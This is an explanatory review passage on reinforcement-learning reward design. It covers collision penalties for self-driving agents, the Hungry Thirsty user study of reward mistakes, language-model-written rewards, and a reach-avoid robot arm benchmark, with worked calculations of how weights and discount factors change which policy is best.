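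Knox and colleagues compare these distances with police-reported crashes in the United States. To estimate the crash rate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17, they multiplied that age group's rate by 37, an estimate of the added risk at an illegal blood alcohol level. Even the strictest of the nine rewards, for the crowd task, favoured driving over parking at about 2,000 times the drunk teenagers' crash rate.

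Knox and colleagues offer these human figures only as rough bounds on what society tolerates, but the gap is so wide that better figures would hardly matter.

They suggest making the penalty less arbitrary by expressing every term in money. The US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If each kilometre of driving were worth a dollar in total to everyone affected, a car would have to drive more than 11.6 million kilometres per fatal crash for the benefit to outweigh the loss of life alone. Some other terms are harder to price, such as breaking the law, which can lead to fines, lost time or a prison sentence and also costs the police and the courts money.

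Even a well-chosen penalty can lose its effect during training. Knox warns about algorithms that clip rewards to a fixed range. If a collision gives a reward of −1,000,000, reaching the goal gives 1 and the algorithm clips everything to between −1 and 1, the two events end up with equal weight. Discounting also weakens penalties that arrive late. With steps of a tenth of a second and γ = 0.99, a reward 23 seconds away keeps a tenth of its value and one 69 seconds away keeps a thousandth, so the penalty for a crash barely affects a decision that led to it a minute earlier.

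### The car that never moves

Published penalties are small partly because untrained agents crash often. Suppose a new agent crashes once per kilometre. In the 10 km example it earns 10 points per kilometre, so any C above 10 makes driving worse than parking. At C = 10,000,000, driving scores worse than parking until the agent averages a million kilometres between crashes. Parking is the correct choice for a policy that crashes more often than that, so the agent may stop driving and never collect the experience it would need to improve.

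*DriveMind* (2025), a paper on driving rewards that use vision-language models, reports that a baseline agent trained only on a collision penalty converged to a speed near zero. In another baseline, large safety penalties dominated the reward for smooth driving, and the agent was often too cautious.

Staying parked can even be the best possible policy. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier driving system whose reward only penalised collisions and leaving the road. In traffic that reacts to the car, standing still maximises that reward. The system learned to drive anyway, partly because it also imitated recorded drivers and partly because its traffic replayed recordings and would run into a stationary car.

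Knox and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose two ways around it: start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small collision weight and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. In the second approach, the temporary weight is a shaping reward that disappears by the end, so the agent finishes training on the reward the designer wants. They object to leaving the weight low because the right penalty for a crash doesn't depend on how well the agent drives.

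They did not test either proposal. The 10 km example suggests that the second would be delicate, since the penalty has to stay below ten times the number of kilometres the agent currently drives per crash. An agent that crashes every 100 km can train with a penalty of up to 1,000, but if the designer raises it to 10,000,000 too early, parking becomes the better choice again. The designer therefore has to wait for the agent to improve before raising the penalty, and measuring that improvement takes more driving as crashes become rarer. If the agent never reaches a million kilometres per crash, it will end up parked, and a designer who requires that level of safety should want it to.

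A driving agent can also learn to stay still when the penalties are small. Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach, a widely used driving agent whose shaped reward is higher when the car matches a desired speed, position and heading. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a waiting car gets the full speed reward. Lights in CARLA are red for long periods and green for short ones, and the agent sometimes learned to stay stopped when the light turned green. In another training set-up, it stopped driving altogether on many routes, because a stationary car keeps a perfect position and heading.

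### Driving rewards since the audit

The papers in the audit date from 2017 to 2020, and the complaint about their weights was common at the time. *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021) reported that most driving rewards were linear combinations of terms, relied heavily on expert knowledge and were difficult to balance.

Three years later, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most papers still added up their reward terms, with either no weights or weights tuned by hand. The simplest collision penalties were the same for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Nine papers had no term for comfort, and none adjusted the reward to the driving context, such as the weather or the type of road.

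Abouelazm and colleagues also describe a car blocked by an obstacle. If the reward penalizes every moment of delay, crashing may bring a smaller penalty than waiting. The roundabout reward from the audit has this flaw. It subtracts 0.1 every tenth of a second and 10 for a collision, so waiting more than ten seconds brings a larger penalty than crashing.

They found only one method for validating a whole reward, Knox and colleagues' set of checks, and they consider it hard to apply. One check is whether a reward encourages undesirable behaviour, but nobody can go through every situation in city traffic by hand. They suggest building an automatic tool on software that generates dangerous scenarios. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) partly meets this need with a metric that compares a reward with a person's stated preferences. The results can mislead if those preferences don't reflect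 what the person believes.

Shaping remains popular. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists dense rewards for heading and smooth steering, and a small bonus for every time step without a collision. A parked car can collect that bonus indefinitely. *CRAFT* (2026), a method for fine-tuning driving policies, discourages idling with another term that penalizes driving too slowly when the car should be moving and a check shows that the path ahead is clear.

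Some researchers have tried ranking objectives instead of weighting them. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend rulebooks, which rank rules by priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) puts safety first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort, and applies this order to cars crossing intersections without traffic lights.

A ranking like this prevents any amount of progress from outweighing a crash, but if safety came strictly first, the car would again stay parked, because driving always carries some risk. Abouelazm and colleagues describe an earlier ranking method that handles this with a threshold for each objective, which the designer must tune by hand. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) also arranges its objectives in a hierarchy, but it gives progress a high priority and still combines the objectives in a weighted sum.

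Jaeger and colleagues, who cite the audit, went furthest in removing shaping. Their agent earns one point for each percent of the route it completes, so it can never collect more than 100 points. Breaking a minor rule, such as a speed limit, reduces what the agent earns at that moment. A collision ends the run and also deducts one point.

They compared this reward with Roach's at two mini-batch sizes. A mini-batch is the set of recorded steps that the algorithm uses for each update, and larger ones let researchers spread training over many machines. The table shows the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor that falls with every infraction.

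| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's shaped reward | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

The hints in Roach's reward helped at the smaller size, but the agent trained on them got stuck at the larger size. Jaeger and colleagues' agent, trained on 30 times as much data as earlier work, reached 64, compared with 22 for Roach in its original configuration and 73 for a planner with hand-written rules. These results come from simulated towns where the agent had trained.

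Yet this reward fails the audit's most basic test, because a crash halfway along the route earns 50 − 1 = 49 points and staying parked earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the penalty small so that an agent that is just learning doesn't lose points for starting to drive. Their agent still collided with vehicles far less often than Roach did (0.36 compared with 2.42 on the benchmark's measure), and it almost never hit pedestrians.

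This happens because an agent that crashes also loses the reward for the rest of its route. If it can complete the trip safely, it is choosing between 100 points and 49, so it has good reason to avoid the crash. The flaw matters when a safe trip isn't possible, for example in thick fog or on ice, because the reward still favours setting out. A bad indifference point is therefore weak evidence of how well a trained car drives in normal conditions, but it does show whether the reward would ever keep the car off the road.

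Recent work on self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the cars, supports this reading. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The reward is 0.25 for each waypoint, with waypoints about five seconds apart. The penalty for hitting another vehicle grows with speed and reaches at most about 2.4 at 50 km/h, less than the reward for ten waypoints. Ignoring some small terms, driving and staying parked earn the same reward at roughly one crash every 0.7 km, about the same rate as in the audited papers. But Gigaflow, the earlier system whose reward they followed, was reported to drive more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road.

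Sisask and colleagues published their weights in full and traced many of their failures to the reward. They inspected 110 red-light violations by one policy in CARLA. About 84 per cent probably came from a difference between the training and benchmark rules. In the rest, the car drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane. This was a loophole by the audit's standards, because the line covered only the car's own lane and the penalty applied only to crossing it. The policy also ran stop signs, which carried no penalty in training because the map didn't distinguish them from yield signs, a missing attribute by the same standards. Of 117 stop-sign violations, 14 per cent created dangerous situations.

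Low crash rates in self-play may not carry over to other traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained one set of driving policies on a simple reward for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and another on a reward with added terms for comfort and lane alignment. Both sets had low collision rates among cars that drove the same way. Neither generalised to traffic controlled by a standard rule-based driver model, so the added terms did not solve the problem.

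## Thirty trained practitioners write a reward for a small grid world

All the driving researchers who explained how they chose their rewards had used trial and error. But city traffic is complicated, so their mistakes might be due more to the difficulty of driving than to how they designed rewards. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning a much simpler task and told them exactly what counted as success. Sixteen still submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in some layouts.

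### The Hungry Thirsty task

The agent moves around a small square grid with food in one corner, water in another and a few walls. Each run lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. A good agent therefore drinks, walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty and walks back to the water.

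The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking matters only because a thirsty agent can't eat.

The reward consists of four numbers, one for each condition the agent can be in:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]

The reward that copies the task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Designers can often speed up learning by adding a penalty for hunger or a reward for not being thirsty. In an earlier, 2009 version of the task, the best reward was [−0.05, −0.01, 1, 0.5], which penalizes hunger slightly less if the agent has drunk.

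### One reward, several learning algorithms

Before involving people, Booth and colleagues tested whether a reward that works well in one training set-up also works well in another. They gave each of the four numbers one of nine values from −1 to 1 and dropped the combinations that obviously make it best to drink forever, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward and ranked the rewards by the total task metric over all 2,000 training runs. Then they repeated this with other discount factors and another learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates.

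They also compared 107 rewards across Q-learning and three algorithms that use neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN). People in the later user study had written these rewards, all of which produced the right behaviour in the easy layouts.

The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between pairs of rankings. It is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated.

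| Rewards ranked | Set-ups compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 5,196 | γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 5,196 | learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |
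| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |

If ties are ignored, a correlation of 0.04 means that two rankings order a pair of rewards the same way 52 per cent of the time, and a correlation of 0.12 means they do so 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Some of this disagreement may be chance, since each score averages only ten agents and many rewards probably perform about equally well. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best, as well as how the agent learns, because at γ = 0.5 the agent looks about two steps ahead, while the food and water are at least three steps apart. Changing the learning rate can't change which policy is best, so its correlation of 0.11 is the least confounded of the first four results.

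When trained on the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN agents were fed for a total of 232,055 steps over 5,000 training runs, or about 46 steps per run. A2C agents were fed for a total of 107 steps, so they almost never ate. Booth and colleagues repeated this comparison 30 more times and again found a significant difference, so the extreme cases were not flukes.

They call this *reward overfitting*. A reward is overfitted if it beats another reward in the set-up where it was tuned but loses to that reward across a wider range of set-ups. This matters for research as well as for products, because if a laboratory tunes a reward with its own algorithm and then runs a rival algorithm on the same reward, the rival starts at a disadvantage.

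The same reward came first in both rankings in only one of the six comparisons between algorithms, the one between PPO and A2C. That reward was the plain task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1].

### What the thirty participants wrote

The participants came from four American research universities, and each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. They talked aloud as they worked, so Booth and colleagues could analyse their reasoning as well as their results. Each received $40, and the ten whose agents scored highest received another $10.

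All the available algorithms could learn from the plain task metric, yet 97 per cent of the participants shaped their reward. The bonus partly explains this, because it depended on the task metric summed over all of training. An agent that learned sooner scored higher, and shaping can speed up learning.

The participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards. To check the final ones, Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each reward directly, so an unlucky training run could not affect the result. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when the two were in opposite corners. The participants had to write a reward that worked in any layout, so the other 16, or 53 per cent, had failed to specify the task.

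The first 12 participants worked on a 6 × 6 grid and struggled, so Booth and colleagues gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid. The success rate in opposite corners was 4 out of 12 on the larger grid and 10 out of 18 on the smaller one. The groups are small, but the difference suggests that rewards are harder to write for even modestly larger tasks.

Twenty-two participants tried more than one reward and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. The study also reports that 15 of them overfitted their rewards. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward each person had tried, using standard versions of PPO, A2C and DDQN. They counted a participant as overfitting if an abandoned reward beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 fed steps with any of the three algorithms.

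This evidence is weaker than the 53 per cent figure. A margin of 20,000 over 5,000 training runs is only four steps per run, and the test had nine chances to find a better reward for a participant who had tried four. Some individual differences are still large. Participant P20 tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN, then abandoned it for [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031.

### Why participant P25's agent drinks forever

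Participant P25 submitted [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1] and explained each number. Being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, so it gets 1, and being both is worst, so it gets −1. P25 thought being only hungry was better than being only thirsty, so the first gets 0.3 and the second gets −0.35. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though P25's reasoning sounds sensible.

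An agent that keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty. It earns 0.3 per step, or 60 over a run of 200 steps, and scores zero on the task metric. To see why it shouldn't leave, suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the 4 × 4 grid, and ignore discounting. Each part of a trip can be compared with the 0.3 per step that the agent would have earned by drinking:

- **Walking to the food.** The agent is still hungry but not thirsty, so it earns the same 0.3 and loses nothing.
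- **Eating.** Thirst arrives with probability 0.1 per step, so the agent can expect about nine steps in the best condition. Each is worth 0.7 more than drinking, for a gain of 6.3.
- **Getting thirsty.** For one step the agent is thirsty but not yet hungry, which earns 0.65 less than drinking.
- **Walking back.** For nine steps the agent is hungry and thirsty. Each step earns 1.3 less than drinking, for a loss of 11.7.

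The total is 6.3 − 0.65 − 11.7, or about −6. Even a successful trip leaves the agent worse off than staying at the water, and more than half the time the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food. If the food is only three steps away, a successful trip leaves the agent 1.75 better off, although losses from trips cut short by thirst cancel most of that gain. Under the plain task metric, drinking adds nothing to the score and any meal raises it, so the agent leaves the water in both layouts.

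P25's mistake was common. Booth and colleagues found that 83 per cent of participants chose numbers by judging how good each condition was. But the algorithm adds up rewards over time, so a small positive number for a mediocre condition becomes a large total if the agent can stay in it. Judging each condition separately would work if the agent were choosing once among the four. A designer has to consider how long the agent can stay in each condition and what it must go through to reach a better one. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned anything like this.

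Participant P23 recognized the problem, remarking that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. P23 still assigned 0.5 to that condition, and the reward failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

### What the study can't settle

Booth and colleagues call their participants experts, but 29 of the 30 were students, seven of them undergraduates, and a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify. Professional designers also have more than an hour, but they rarely get a task this small or a metric this clear. Booth and colleagues separately surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92 per cent had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

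The study covers one toy task, and its four-number format ruled out some useful kinds of shaping, such as a potential based on the distance to the food. The results support the claim that reward design takes expertise, and suggest that a course in reinforcement learning doesn't provide enough of it. Because the task has no hazard, the study doesn't test how well people weigh a goal against a danger.

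### Writing the outcome down first

Knox, a co-author of the study, gives advice on reward design in his lecture slides, though he warns that the field has no established best practices yet. His main rule is to specify how to measure outcomes and leave it to the agent to work out how to achieve them. He sketches four steps:

1. Find the smallest set of outcomes that separates success from failure, each expressed as an amount per step that adds up to the total for the whole trajectory.
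2. Combine them in a formula with adjustable weights. Knox recommends a plain weighted sum and advises designers to be stubborn about making it work.
3. Adjust the weights until the formula ranks outcomes, and gambles between outcomes, as the designer would.
4. Evaluate the result, and return to an earlier step if necessary.

In the third step, the designer compares complete trajectories, which avoids P25's mistake. For Hungry Thirsty, the procedure could stop after the first step, since the number of fed steps is the only outcome that matters.

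Knox also recommends rewards whose total has a plain meaning. If an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal, its return is minus the number of steps it took. If the agent instead loses 1 point only for steps that don't lead towards the goal, its return is minus the number of mistakes. This second reward will be wrong if the goal moves or the designer has misjudged which steps lead there.

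Designers who still want shaping should keep it in a separate function and plot both the shaped and true returns during training. If the shaped return rises while the true one falls, the agent is learning from the shaping rewards at the expense of the task. Knox would also keep two discount factors, one that defines the task and one that only helps the algorithm learn. For tasks that end, he would leave discounting out of the task definition. Booth and colleagues similarly suggest writing the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm.

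This advice is reasonable, but the hard part is the third step, where the designer still has to choose weights for the goal and the hazard. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) follows nearly the same steps but fits the weights to a person's stated preferences, so the person compares outcomes instead of inventing numbers.

### Rewards written by language models

An obvious reply to all this is to let a language model write the reward. The best-known early system, described by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the trial and error. It works in a loop:

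1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define the state and the actions. It writes 16 candidate rewards as computer programs.
2. The system trains an agent on each candidate that runs.
3. A fitness function F, which is the task metric, scores the trained agents.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward and a text summary of how F and each term of the reward changed during training. It then writes 16 new versions.

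Each Eureka search has five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, so one task could need up to 400 training runs. Eureka's rewards beat those written by the benchmarks' own researchers on 83 per cent of the 29 simulated robot tasks. The comparison did not obviously favour Eureka, because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards. But the search keeps whichever rewards train best with one algorithm, so it can easily overfit to that algorithm.

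When Ma and colleagues started the search from a human reward, the result beat both that reward and the ordinary Eureka reward on every task they tried. They suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are worse at turning them into a reward. This fits P25, who ranked the four conditions in a defensible order but gave them indefensible values.

Eureka's tasks mostly involved moving a robot or handling an object. The newer evidence is mixed for tasks with a safety term. *Application of LLM Guided Reinforcement Learning in Formation Control with Collision Avoidance* (2025) used Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, to write a reward for agents that must reach a destination in formation without hitting obstacles. The first version covered the destination and the obstacles but did not account for how the terms of the reward affected one another. After feedback from training, the model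 improved the obstacle term, and agents trained on the revised reward reached a 100 per cent success rate sooner than agents trained on a human-designed one.

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) removed the feedback and asked Gemini 3 to write rewards for three simulated tasks: setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and controlling self-driving cars on a highway. Each task had two hidden target rewards with different priorities. In one condition, Gemini 3 received a realistic description of what the target valued. In another, it received a much more detailed one, written by a language model that had seen the target's code. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then ranked 500 trajectories by Gemini 3's reward and by the target, and calculated Kendall's correlation between the two rankings.

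The highway task is the most relevant here because only one of its targets includes safety.

| What the highway target values | Realistic description | Very detailed description |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Average speed and safe distances | 0.27 | 0.17 |

The detailed description led to a perfect ranking when only speed mattered. When Gemini 3 had to weigh speed against distance, even a description drawn from the target's code led to a ranking only slightly better than chance. The gap was similar in the pandemic task, where the detailed description gave a correlation near zero for a target that balanced infections against restrictions, but 0.58 for one that favoured strict rules even when infections were low.

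The insulin task doesn't fit this pattern. The correlation was 0.21 for a target focused on health risks and 0.84 for one that combined the cost of treatment with the risk of death. Each figure averages only three attempts, and the insulin figures varied a lot between attempts. The results are also for first drafts, whereas Eureka had five rounds of feedback.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose a different use for language models. Together, two models first choose a few measurable quantities, such as the number of patients in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. The system then generates pairs of outcomes, such as few critical cases after a long, strict lockdown and more after a mild one. Someone picks the better outcome in each pair, and the system fits the weights on the quantities to those choices. Like Knox's third step, this method compares totals over whole trajectories,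 which avoids the error of scoring single states.

When a language model answered the questions using the same detailed descriptions, the correlation for the health-focused insulin target rose from 0.21 to 0.84. For speed and safe distances on the highway, the correlation reached only 0.20, and it fell to about zero with the realistic description. Comparing whole outcomes helped with some conflicts but didn't solve the one most like reaching a goal while avoiding a hazard. No human stakeholders took part, so we don't know how well people can judge invented outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible.

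Other researchers have language models write only the safety term. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), a person describes the hazard and the model writes a cost function that labels each situation safe or unsafe. The prompt includes instructions to be "a little more conservative" and to count some near misses as unsafe. The model's output therefore sets how close to a hazard counts as unsafe, which a designer would otherwise have to judge. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026), which argues for replacing numerical rewards with instructions in language, concedes that models can write rewards that sound plausible but are unsafe. It suggests having a second model or a formal verifier check these rewards, and having a person approve any change in safety-critical systems.

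### Who supplies the metric

Eureka can distinguish good rewards from bad ones only because the benchmark supplies F. For the 20 tasks with two robot hands, F records only whether the agent succeeded. F may leave out things people care about. For example, when Ma and colleagues replaced the usual feedback with a person's written comments, a simulated humanoid learned to run with a safer and more stable gait. It ran a bit slower than one trained on the best ordinary Eureka reward, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it.

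Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) object in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* that Eureka has to be given a metric for good performance. In their method, LEARN-Opt, language models derive the metric from a written description of the controlled system and the goal, then use it to choose among candidate rewards. They report results as good as Eureka's or better with less prior information. But the average candidate failed, and the results varied so much that they had to run LEARN-Opt several times to find a good reward.

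A generated metric saves work when the description is complete. If the description leaves something out, the reward and the metric can both omit it. Suppose the designer of the room in the first section writes only that the robot should reach its dock. A language model might account for the vase unprompted, but if it doesn't, the metric will give a perfect score to a robot that breaks the vase on its way to the dock. *RDA* (2026), which describes an agent that designs rewards, likewise defines the best reward as the one whose trained policy scores highest against an instruction, so anything missing from both the instruction and the score goes unchecked.

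Even a metric that accounts for the vase may not specify how much worse it is to break the vase than to fail to dock. If F is the rate of safe docking, a broken vase and a robot that stays put count equally as failures, so the search may keep a reward under which the robot often breaks the vase. To prevent that, the designer has to add a penalty for breaking the vase to F and decide how large it should be.

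## A robot arm with a target and an obstacle in one reward

The designer of a reward for a robot arm may want the tip of the arm to reach a target and every part of the arm to stay clear of an obstacle, and usually adds the terms for both goals into one reward. Weihing and Eivazi (2026), in *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning*, built a benchmark for this task with simulated versions of two widely used arms, the UR5e and the Franka Emika Robot.

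### What the designer has to choose

Each run starts with the arm in a random posture and lasts up to 125 steps, or five simulated seconds. At every step the policy adjusts the joint angles. A run succeeds if the tip reaches the target at least once and the arm never hits itself or the obstacle, a sphere in a random place. A collision ends the run early. The run continues after the tip reaches the target, so the arm can keep earning reward by staying there.

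A sparse reward is hopeless here. A random policy has a 0.006 per cent chance of reaching a target with a radius of 1 cm, so the agent would need about two million steps to see its first reward. Weihing and Eivazi therefore add a term for distance:

w_reach × (1 at the target, 0 elsewhere) + w_dist × (2d_max − d)

Here d is the distance from the tip to the target and d_max is the arm's maximum reach. They also tried w_dist × exp(−αd) with α = 20, which is 82 per cent of its maximum at 1 cm, 14 per cent at 10 cm and almost nothing at half a metre. The exponential version worked better without an obstacle, but when there was one, the linear version led to slightly fewer collisions.

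The obstacle enters through a penalty on every link of the arm. Let dᵢ be the distance from link i to the obstacle's centre, minus the obstacle's size. The penalty is

w_obst × Σ max(0, 1 − dᵢ/τ)

A link at distance τ or more from the obstacle adds nothing to the penalty, and a link at the obstacle's surface adds 1. If τ were 20 cm, an arm with one link 5 cm away and another 10 cm away would lose 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 times w_obst at every step it stayed there.

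It is acceptable for a link of the arm to pass 5 cm from the obstacle without touching it. The penalty at that distance helps the agent learn to avoid contact, but it also lowers the reward for a safe route.

| Number | What it sets | Published value |
|---|---|---|
| w_reach | bonus for being at the target | none |
| w_dist | weight on distance to the target | none |
| w_obst | weight on closeness to the obstacle | none |
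| τ | distance at which the penalty starts | none |
| α | sharpness of the exponential distance term | 20 |
| γ | weight of later rewards | 0.97 |
| Target radius | how close counts as reached | 1 or 2 cm |
| Run length | how long the arm can collect rewards | 125 steps |

Only the ratios between the three weights affect which policy is best, but without those ratios or τ, a reader can't work out how much progress offsets a near miss.

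The designer may also want to penalise joint speed and acceleration. A small acceleration penalty made the movements up to 12 per cent gentler but slowed early learning. With a larger one, the arm learned to collide immediately, because a collision ended the run and stopped the penalties. Weihing and Eivazi dropped both terms. The 2d_max in the distance term guards against the same problem by keeping that term positive, so the arm loses future reward if it collides.

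### What the obstacle changed

Without an obstacle, the best UR5e agent reached a 1 cm target in 96.1 per cent of runs and hit itself in 2.2 per cent. With a sphere of 10 cm radius in the workspace, the best agent reached the target in 86.8 per cent of runs, hit itself in 2.7 per cent and hit the obstacle in 4.8 per cent. The obstacle probably made the task harder than this drop of about nine points suggests, because the target was also larger, at 2 cm. The Franka arm's success rate fell only from 98.8 to 95.2 per cent, so the size of the drop depends a good deal on the arm.

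The table gives a more informative comparison, across obstacle sizes, of UR5e agents trained with no obstacle and agents trained with an obstacle of the size used in the test. All figures are percentages. "Neither" is what remains after subtracting successes and both kinds of collision, so it covers runs in which the arm hit nothing but never reached the target.

| Obstacle radius | No obstacle in training: reached | Hit obstacle | Neither | Obstacle in training: reached | Hit obstacle | Neither |
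|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 cm | 84.4 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 88.0 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| 5 cm | 81.3 | 15.6 | 1.1 | 86.0 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| 10 cm | 75.8 | 21.3 | 1.0 | 82.6 | 4.1 | 9.0 |
| 20 cm | 67.3 | 30.1 | 0.8 | 79.6 | 4.0 | 11.7 |
| 30 cm | 60.3 | 37.3 | 0.8 | 78.1 | 4.2 | 12.8 |

Training with the obstacle clearly helped. At 10 cm, it cut obstacle collisions from 21.3 to 4.1 per cent, but successes rose by less than half as much, because runs that never reached the target rose from 1 to 9 per cent and self-collisions from 1.9 to 4.3 per cent.

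The gain in success may be smaller still. Elsewhere in the paper, Weihing and Eivazi give different figures for the agent trained without an obstacle, a success rate of 86.6 per cent and an obstacle collision rate of 10.3 per cent, and they don't explain the difference. If those figures are right, even the best agent trained with the obstacle had a success rate only 0.2 percentage points higher.

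Training with a larger obstacle also made the arm more cautious, as increasing the penalty's weight would, even though the penalty stayed the same. In tests with the same 10 cm sphere, agents trained on a 2.5 cm sphere reached the target in 84.4 per cent of runs and hit the obstacle in 6.6 per cent. Those trained on a 30 cm sphere reached the target in 80.3 per cent and hit the obstacle in 3.3 per cent.

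Some of the collisions had causes other than the reward. Adding each link's distance from the obstacle to the policy's inputs cut the collision rate from 8 to 4.5 per cent. Weihing and Eivazi attribute the lower success rate with large obstacles to the difficulty of finding a route around them, which is plausible. The penalty could also contribute, since a larger obstacle has a larger penalised zone, but the success rates alone can't separate the two explanations.

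### A point, a target and a hazard on a line

A smaller example makes the conflict easy to calculate. A point starts at x = 3, with a target at x = 10 and a hazard at x = 5. After each step it earns

−(10 − x) − w × max(0, 1 − |x − 5|/2)

at its new position. The first part is the distance to the target. The second is a penalty that starts two units from the hazard and reaches w at its centre. The point has three options:

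- drive straight through the hazard to the target;
- stand still at x = 3 forever;
- take a detour, which consists of eight steps at distance 7 from the target, all outside the penalised zone, and then rejoins the line at x = 7.

Driving through takes the point to 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, where it stays and earns zero. The hazard penalty is 0.5w at x = 4, w at x = 5 and 0.5w at x = 6. With γ = 0.9, the discounted costs are

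distance: 6 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 4 + 0.729 × 3 + 0.656 × 2 + 0.590 × 1 = 17.83

hazard: (0.5 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.5) × w = 1.805w

Standing still costs 7 per step forever, or 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70. The detour costs 7 for eight steps, then 3, 2 and 1:

7 × (1 − 0.9⁸)/(1 − 0.9) + 0.9⁸ × 3 + 0.9⁹ × 2 + 0.9¹⁰ × 1 = 39.87 + 2.41 = 42.28

The same sums at γ = 0.99 fill in the rest of the table.

| Return | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
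|---|---|---|
| Drive through | −17.83 − 1.805w | −20.65 − 1.980w |
| Detour | −42.28 | −59.58 |
| Stand still | −70 | −700 |

The detour beats driving through once w exceeds (42.28 − 17.83)/1.805, or about 13.5, at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 the threshold is (59.58 − 20.65)/1.980, or about 19.7. With w = 15, the agent therefore goes around the hazard at γ = 0.9 (−42.3 against −44.9) but drives through it at γ = 0.99 (−50.4 against −59.6).

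Raising γ had the opposite effect in the room with the vase, because the robot's only reward there came on arrival. Here the reward penalizes distance at every step. A higher γ gives more weight to the detour's eight heavily penalized steps, while the hazard penalty comes early and hardly changes. Advice such as "use a higher discount factor for safety" would therefore be right for the vase room's reward but wrong for this one.

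Suppose a wall blocks the detour. At γ = 0.9, standing still beats driving through the hazard if w exceeds (70 − 17.83)/1.805, or about 28.9. At γ = 0.99, the threshold is (700 − 20.65)/1.980, or about 343. With w = 40, the best policy at γ = 0.9 is to stand still forever, which returns −70 compared with −90.0 for driving through. At γ = 0.99, the best policy is to drive through, which returns −99.9 compared with −700 for standing still. As in the room, the discount factor determines how much risk the agent takes.

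This reward works even less well if contact ends the run, as it does in the arm benchmark. Reaching x = 5 would then stop all further penalties, for a return of −10.5 − 1.4w at γ = 0.9. With w = 15, that return is −31.5, which is better than the detour's. The detour wins only if w exceeds about 22.7. Adding 20 points to every step, in the manner of 2d_max, removes the incentive to crash, because an agent that crashes on the second step loses all the later points.

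### Robots that stopped short of the goal

*Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots* (Khatib, 1986) addressed a version of this conflict without learning, by steering robots with artificial forces. The goal attracts the tip of the arm, and obstacles repel the closest point of each link. The repulsion grows without limit near an obstacle's surface and vanishes beyond a set distance, which plays the role of τ. Khatib used the method on a real PUMA 560 arm to avoid moving obstacles in real time.

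He also described the method's main weakness, which is that in a cluttered space the forces can cancel and the robot can settle in a stable position before it reaches its goal. Such a position is a *local minimum*, where every small move looks worse although a better position exists further away. Khatib thought local tricks could free the robot from some of these positions, but that complex tasks would need planning over the whole space.

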